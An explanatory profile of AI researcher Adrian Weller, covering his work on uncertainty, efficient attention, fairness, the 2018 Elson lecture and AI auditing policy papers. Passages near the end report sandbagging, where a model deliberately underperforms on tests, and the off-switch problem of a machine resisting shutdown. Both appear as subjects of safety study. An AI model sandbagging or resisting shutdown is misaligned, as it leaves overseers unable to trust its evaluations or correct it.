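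People working with these sets did better than people who saw only the model's top answer. On hard cases, however, the sets could become too long to be useful. The team therefore left some cases entirely to the human expert and gave sets only for the rest, which they proved can make the remaining sets smaller. Participants found these sets more useful than the ordinary ones, though they did not necessarily make better decisions with them.

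The experiment also fits Weller's view that transparency is a means to other ends. A prediction set doesn't explain the model's answer, but the sets still helped people decide.

With another team, Weller worked on explaining a model's uncertainty. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that takes an input the model is uncertain about and searches for a realistic change that would make the model more confident. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, for example, the method might close or open the loop at the top. In a user study, the method helped people see which features of an input were causing the uncertainty. Weller has since co-authored work on uncertainty in large language models (2024) and on tailoring the form of AI support to individual decision-makers (2025).

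### Performers

Weller's work on faster computation continued throughout this period. In *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for attention. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, use attention to compare every piece of a text with every other, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work. A Performer gives each piece a list of random features, and combining two lists gives close to the right weight for that pair on average. It can then add up the features across the whole text once and use the totals for every piece, without computing the pairs one by one, so doubling the length only doubles the work. In tests on images, text and protein sequences, Performers were competitive with other fast methods. Weller was the last of thirteen authors, and had been publishing on random features with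 Krzysztof Choromanski, the first author, since 2017. In later papers, they reduced the memory that Performers need and looked for more accurate random features. Since 2023, Weller's student Isaac Reid has led a series of papers with them that applies random features to graphs.

### The Turing AI Fellowship

Weller received a five-year Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship, a type of award for mid-career researchers. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes much of the country's public research funding, announced his grant and fourteen others on 27 November 2020 in *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world class AI research*.

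The government put £20 million into the fifteen fellowships, which would be about £1.3 million each if split equally. UKRI did not give individual amounts in its announcement. Outside partners had promised the group more than £10 million in cash and other support, but UKRI did not name Weller's partners.

The grant was for new theory and algorithms in fairness, interpretability and robustness. Weller was to ground the work in criminal justice and healthcare, where decisions matter a great deal and the desired outcomes are fairly clear. In the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows* (2020), he said that machine learning could make sound judicial decisions more consistent and efficient, but that it also raised ethical concerns, which the work would address. Weller's undated recruitment notice for the same programme adds the aim that people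 and AI systems should perform well together as well as separately.

The original five years of Weller's Turing AI Fellowship have probably ended. Another fellow from the same round, Raul Santos-Rodriguez, held his grant from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *8032 EPSRC Turing AI Fellowship*. The government's list of fellows, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, still included Weller in February 2025 but has no end dates. Weller wrote on his own page in July 2026 that he "holds" the fellowship. He may have started later, received an extension, or simply kept the title.

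Several of his papers since 2020 match the grant's aims, especially in criminal justice. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) compared police records with a national survey of drug use. Differences in how often people used marijuana could not alone explain the racial gap in arrests, though where and how often they bought it explained part of the rest. The gap had widened in most counties over the previous decade, most of all in states that legalised the drug in that period. This matters for algorithms because a model trained on arrest records learns to predict whom the police arrest rather than who breaks the law.

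Weller's research also depends on his group. In July 2026 he listed eight PhD students, two of them co-supervised. Former group members Umang Bhatt, who led the interview study, and Miri Zilka, who worked on the marijuana paper, now hold faculty posts at Cambridge.

### Recent papers

In 2017 Weller suggested that researchers would make more progress on judging explanations if they took one setting at a time. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to certification and describes a pilot in the financial industry. Certifying a system for a context means judging it for a particular use, since a model good enough to sort customer emails may not be good enough to decide who gets a loan.

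Another 2025 paper, *From Dormant to Deleted*, deals with unlearning, the removal of particular training data's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. A company might need to do this when someone withdraws consent for the use of their records. But the information may only be dormant, and further training can bring it back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by controlling how unlearning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

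Weller also returned to the use of cryptography for fairness. Some models decline to answer when they are unsure, which is usually a sensible precaution. But a dishonest lender could make its model report false uncertainty about applicants the lender wanted to reject. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic safeguard against this.

His newest work is mostly on other subjects. In July, his page listed eight journal and main conference papers dated 2026, none with fairness, explanation or privacy in its title. They include a *Nature* paper on how people reason about unfamiliar games, a method for training language models with less memory, and further work on random features for graphs.

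## What has he done at the Turing Institute and CFI, and what has he argued in public?

Alongside his research, Weller has spent about ten years running programmes, organising meetings and advising public bodies, mostly through The Alan Turing Institute and CFI. He has argued that people should trust an AI system only when there is evidence that it deserves trust, and that a person must always answer for what the system does. He made this case at length in a 2018 lecture. He later co-wrote three policy papers that propose ways for outsiders to check what AI developers are doing.

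### The Turing Institute

Weller became a Turing Fellow in 2016, according to DeepAI's entry on him, which cites no sources. An early World Economic Forum biography describes him as leading work on fairness, transparency and privacy in that role. He helped run an Institute workshop on interpretable algorithms in 2017 and another in 2018 on data trusts, in which trustees manage people's data on their behalf.

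The Institute announced Weller as Programme Director for AI on 8 February 2018. The Alan Turing Institute says it opened as a centre for data science and added AI to its remit only in 2017, so the programme was still new. According to GNS (2018), a US health-data company, the job was to promote both innovation and ethics in AI. GNS reported the appointment because Weller sat on its board, a commercial tie he does not mention on his own page.

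His list of events is the clearest guide to what he did as director. It includes a series of workshops on fairness in AI, held in 2021 and 2022 with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. In March 2021 he held a public conversation about safe and ethical AI with Tabitha Goldstaub of the AI Council, which advised the government. AIhub's *AI UK* (2021) reports her view that big companies neglect ethical AI unless regulators force them to act, but does not give his. How far he shaped the Institute's research is harder to judge, since a programme director mostly coordinates other people's projects.

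Neither Weller nor the Institute seems to have published the date when he stopped being Programme Director, but his title seems to have changed between March and October 2023. In March 2023 the Institute announced a strategy built around health, the environment and national security, which may explain the change. An earlier date, 20 May 2022, is also possible. On that day Hertford College's *Mike Wooldridge to lead AI expansion at Alan Turing Institute* (2022) announced that Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, would head a new programme on the foundations of AI, but it does not mention Weller.

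The Sidney Sussex College profile of Weller is weak evidence that he was still Programme Director after June 2022. Although it mentions his MBE, it also places him on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which he had left by April that year. The college probably added the honour without updating the rest.

He now heads Safe and Ethical AI, which he already led as Programme Director, so he seems to have given up the broader job and kept this part. Since the change, he has co-organised a 2025 event on AI and journalism for the Institute.

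The Institute has since turned towards defence and national security. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called for that focus and new leadership, and two months later the chief executive announced she was leaving. Her successor, George Williamson, came from a government centre that develops technology for national security and was due to start in May 2026. UKRI, the Institute's public funder, praised its science in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* but called for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money.

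In July 2026 Weller still described himself as head of Safe and Ethical AI, so he apparently kept the post after the change of leadership. He gives no budget, staff numbers or current projects, so the work could have shrunk or changed direction even though his title is the same.

### CFI

At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Weller first led a project called Trust and Transparency. The centre describes the project's purpose as understanding how AI systems reach decisions, when people can rely on them and when they may fail. In 2017 he helped organise a day on trust in intelligent machines at the centre's conference. He also worked on the different purposes of transparency during this period.

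A second CFI project concerned faith and AI. The centre argued that debates about AI often leave out religious communities, although religion shapes many people's moral views. Weller held consultations with religious leaders at St George's House, Windsor, in 2018 and 2019. He now directs CFI's Trust and Society programme.

### Advisory work

| Body | Weller's role | What the body did |
|---|---|---|
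| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Advisory board member from late 2018; left by April 2022 | Advised the UK government; reviewed online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions |
| UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics | Member | Drafted the first version of a recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021 |
| House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems | Specialist adviser | Held an inquiry and reported in December 2023 |
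| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Board member | Brings together researchers and policymakers; held its first conference in 2025 |

The Lords committee, set up on 31 January 2023, studied weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. According to Computer Weekly, it asked whether such weapons might escalate conflicts and whether armed forces could use them safely and lawfully. The committee concluded, among other things, that the government must win democratic support for these weapons and give Parliament a larger say, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

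The committee's members are responsible for those conclusions. A specialist adviser helps them understand the evidence but has no vote. The report does not show which points Weller influenced.

### The Elson lecture

Weller gave the annual Elson Ethics Lecture in St George's Chapel, Windsor, on 26 September 2018. In the published transcript (Weller 2018, *Elson Ethics Lecture*), he argues that persuading people to trust AI more is not a benefit in itself, because trusting something makes a person vulnerable to it and the trust may be misplaced. He draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who looks for competence, honesty and reliability in people before trusting them.

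He then lists reliable performance, fairness, privacy, transparency and "appropriate influence" as the equivalents for a machine. He argues that well-founded trust can follow if developers can provide measures of these qualities.

He uses examples to show how systems fail. One image classifier labelled a picture a panda with 58% confidence. After researchers changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. In a video taken from a moving car, strips of tape on a stop sign caused a vision system to classify it as a 45 speed limit sign until the car was too close to stop.

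To illustrate fairness, he showed a soap dispenser that worked for a light-skinned hand but did not respond to a dark-skinned man until the man held a white tissue under it. To illustrate transparency, he asked the audience to follow a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ended in an instruction such as raising a hand or stomping. Some of the audience did the wrong action, although researchers often recommend decision trees as easy to understand.

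He used "influence" to mean the power of companies to choose what people see. A system built to win clicks may serve people's passing impulses instead of their long-term interests, and a slight nudge to millions of people could affect an election. He was wary of restricting speech, but pointed out that the law already bans hate speech and the marketing of alcohol to children.

Weller's list does not specify how reliable or fair a system has to be, and he acknowledged that improving one quality can make another worse. He left those choices to public discussion, informed by researchers who can explain what is technically possible.

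He also said that an AI tool is never ultimately responsible for anything, so whoever puts it into use must answer when it goes wrong. In the interview after the lecture, he called legal personhood for algorithms "a very dangerous idea" because it would let people blame the software. He thought it reasonable to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, since a programming error can recur thousands or millions of times. He wrote about accountability again in a *Daily Telegraph* article in November 2020.

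Weller's rule that whoever deploys a system is responsible for it is easiest to apply when one organisation builds and runs the system. But today one company may train a general-purpose model, another may build a product on it, and a customer may decide how to use the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper he co-wrote, focuses on developers because they control what the underlying systems can do. The two positions are compatible, but the lecture does not explain how to divide the blame.

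### What has changed since 2018

Much of what Weller told his audience about the limits of AI is now out of date. He showed a captioning program that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat and described a plane that had nearly crashed onto a road as parked at an airport. Google Translate had turned "his car and her car" into French that didn't distinguish the owners. Current models routinely handle such pictures and sentences.

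He also said that AI was "still very far" from general intelligence or common-sense reasoning, and that people still wrote nearly all computer code. He said self-driving cars could save many lives if engineers got them to work. Brundage and colleagues now describe Waymo's driverless cars as highly capable in their own domain. In November 2026, AIhub reported, Levent Alpöge announced that he had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an AI model.

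His warning about deliberately altered inputs has held up better. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to attack a system's safeguards instead of testing only ordinary use. They also discuss sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Sandbagging is a problem for the lecture's central proposal, because a measure of trustworthiness is useful only if the system behaves the same way during the test and afterwards.

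### Extreme risk and regulation

The interviewer at Windsor asked Weller about Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. Weller said he would not dismiss such concerns, and that a machine would not need consciousness to be dangerous. He said it could be dangerous because it was very good at following an instruction too literally. He imagined a self-driving car that is told to get from Windsor Castle to Paddington as fast as possible and drives through red lights and buildings.

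He thought AI was far from escaping human control "at least for the foreseeable future". Since nobody could predict what AI systems would be able to do in the distant future, he favoured working on fairness, transparency and privacy, which were already useful and would probably help later. That was a sensible way to choose research under uncertainty, but those methods may not be enough for much more capable systems.

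Weller also discussed the off-switch problem. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it cannot achieve the goal while off. One promising answer he described is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had already worked this out as a simple game. Suppose a machine thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of

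0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2,

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and will stop only the harmful action, letting the owner decide is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide, and it would lose if the owner might switch it off by mistake. So the solution depends on the machine staying uncertain and the owner judging well, and neither is easy to guarantee.

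In an undated statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Weller says he is "passionate" about making AI safe and ethical. He mentions attending the institute's AI safety workshops in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California, but does not estimate the risk of a catastrophe. He also advises Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These affiliations show that he takes the subject seriously, but not what he would do about the risk now.

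In 2018 he spoke cautiously about regulation. He said "reflex regulatory responses" would be the wrong idea and praised the government for creating the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to think about the issues over the long term. He also saw a role for standards bodies, and said the big technology companies were trying to be helpful by setting up the Partnership on AI. He hoped good ethical guidelines would encourage responsible innovation.

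### Three policy papers

Weller's three policy papers address a problem the lecture left open, which is how outsiders can get reliable evidence about an AI developer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which has almost sixty authors, proposes that developers make claims others can verify. For instance, a company that says it protects users' privacy should provide evidence that an outsider can test. The paper's proposals include independent audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, records of how a system was built, and hardware that makes some claims easier to check.

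A company could satisfy this proposal with claims that are true but unimportant. It might prove that it encrypts its data but make no claim about how often its model gives dangerous advice. According to the paper, verifiable claims are only one part of trustworthy development, and laws and their enforcement matter too. That is fair, but the proposal then depends on someone else deciding which claims a company has to make.

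*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and 17 others, 2024) examines how governments could use computing power to monitor AI development, direct resources towards beneficial work and enforce rules. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies make. Governments can therefore count chips, find out who has them and restrict who gets more, none of which is possible with an idea or a copied file.

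A rough calculation shows the scale. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or nearly 800 years. A company could do the same work in about a month with 10,000 such chips, but a facility of that size is hard to hide.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that required 10²⁵ operations will need only an eighth as many three years later, well below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues reply that developers with the most computing power will usually reach new abilities first, which gives governments some warning before others can reach them with less computation. They also recommend reviewing the controls regularly and exempting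 small-scale users. Computing power is therefore more useful for predicting where new risks will first appear than for containing them permanently.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than the 2020 paper. It proposes that independent experts examine the companies building the most capable AI, with access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a whole company, since a well-controlled public chatbot reveals little about an internal tool with wider permissions. They define four levels of assurance:

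| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with some internal information | Possible |
| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Parts of a system's internal workings, company records and staff from several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | All models in full, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
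| 4: very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but are unlikely to uncover deliberate fraud.

Some of Weller's technical research is relevant to the problem of access. In 2023 and 2024 he co-wrote papers on cryptographic proofs that let a company show it trained a model fairly, or with a privacy guarantee, without revealing the model or its data. These methods could let auditors check some claims without seeing trade secrets, but they would not help much in assessing a company's culture or management.

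A serious objection to the auditing proposal is that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed how badly auditors can fail, and auditing firms that depend on a few large clients have reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they examine, and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. They also want a separate body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work.

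They concede that this may not be enough, because even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may hope that a favourable report will bring more work. They therefore call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

A government-backed body that can discipline auditors is a firmer approach than the one Weller favoured in 2018. This may mean his views have changed, but he is one of 48 authors, and the paper includes a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.
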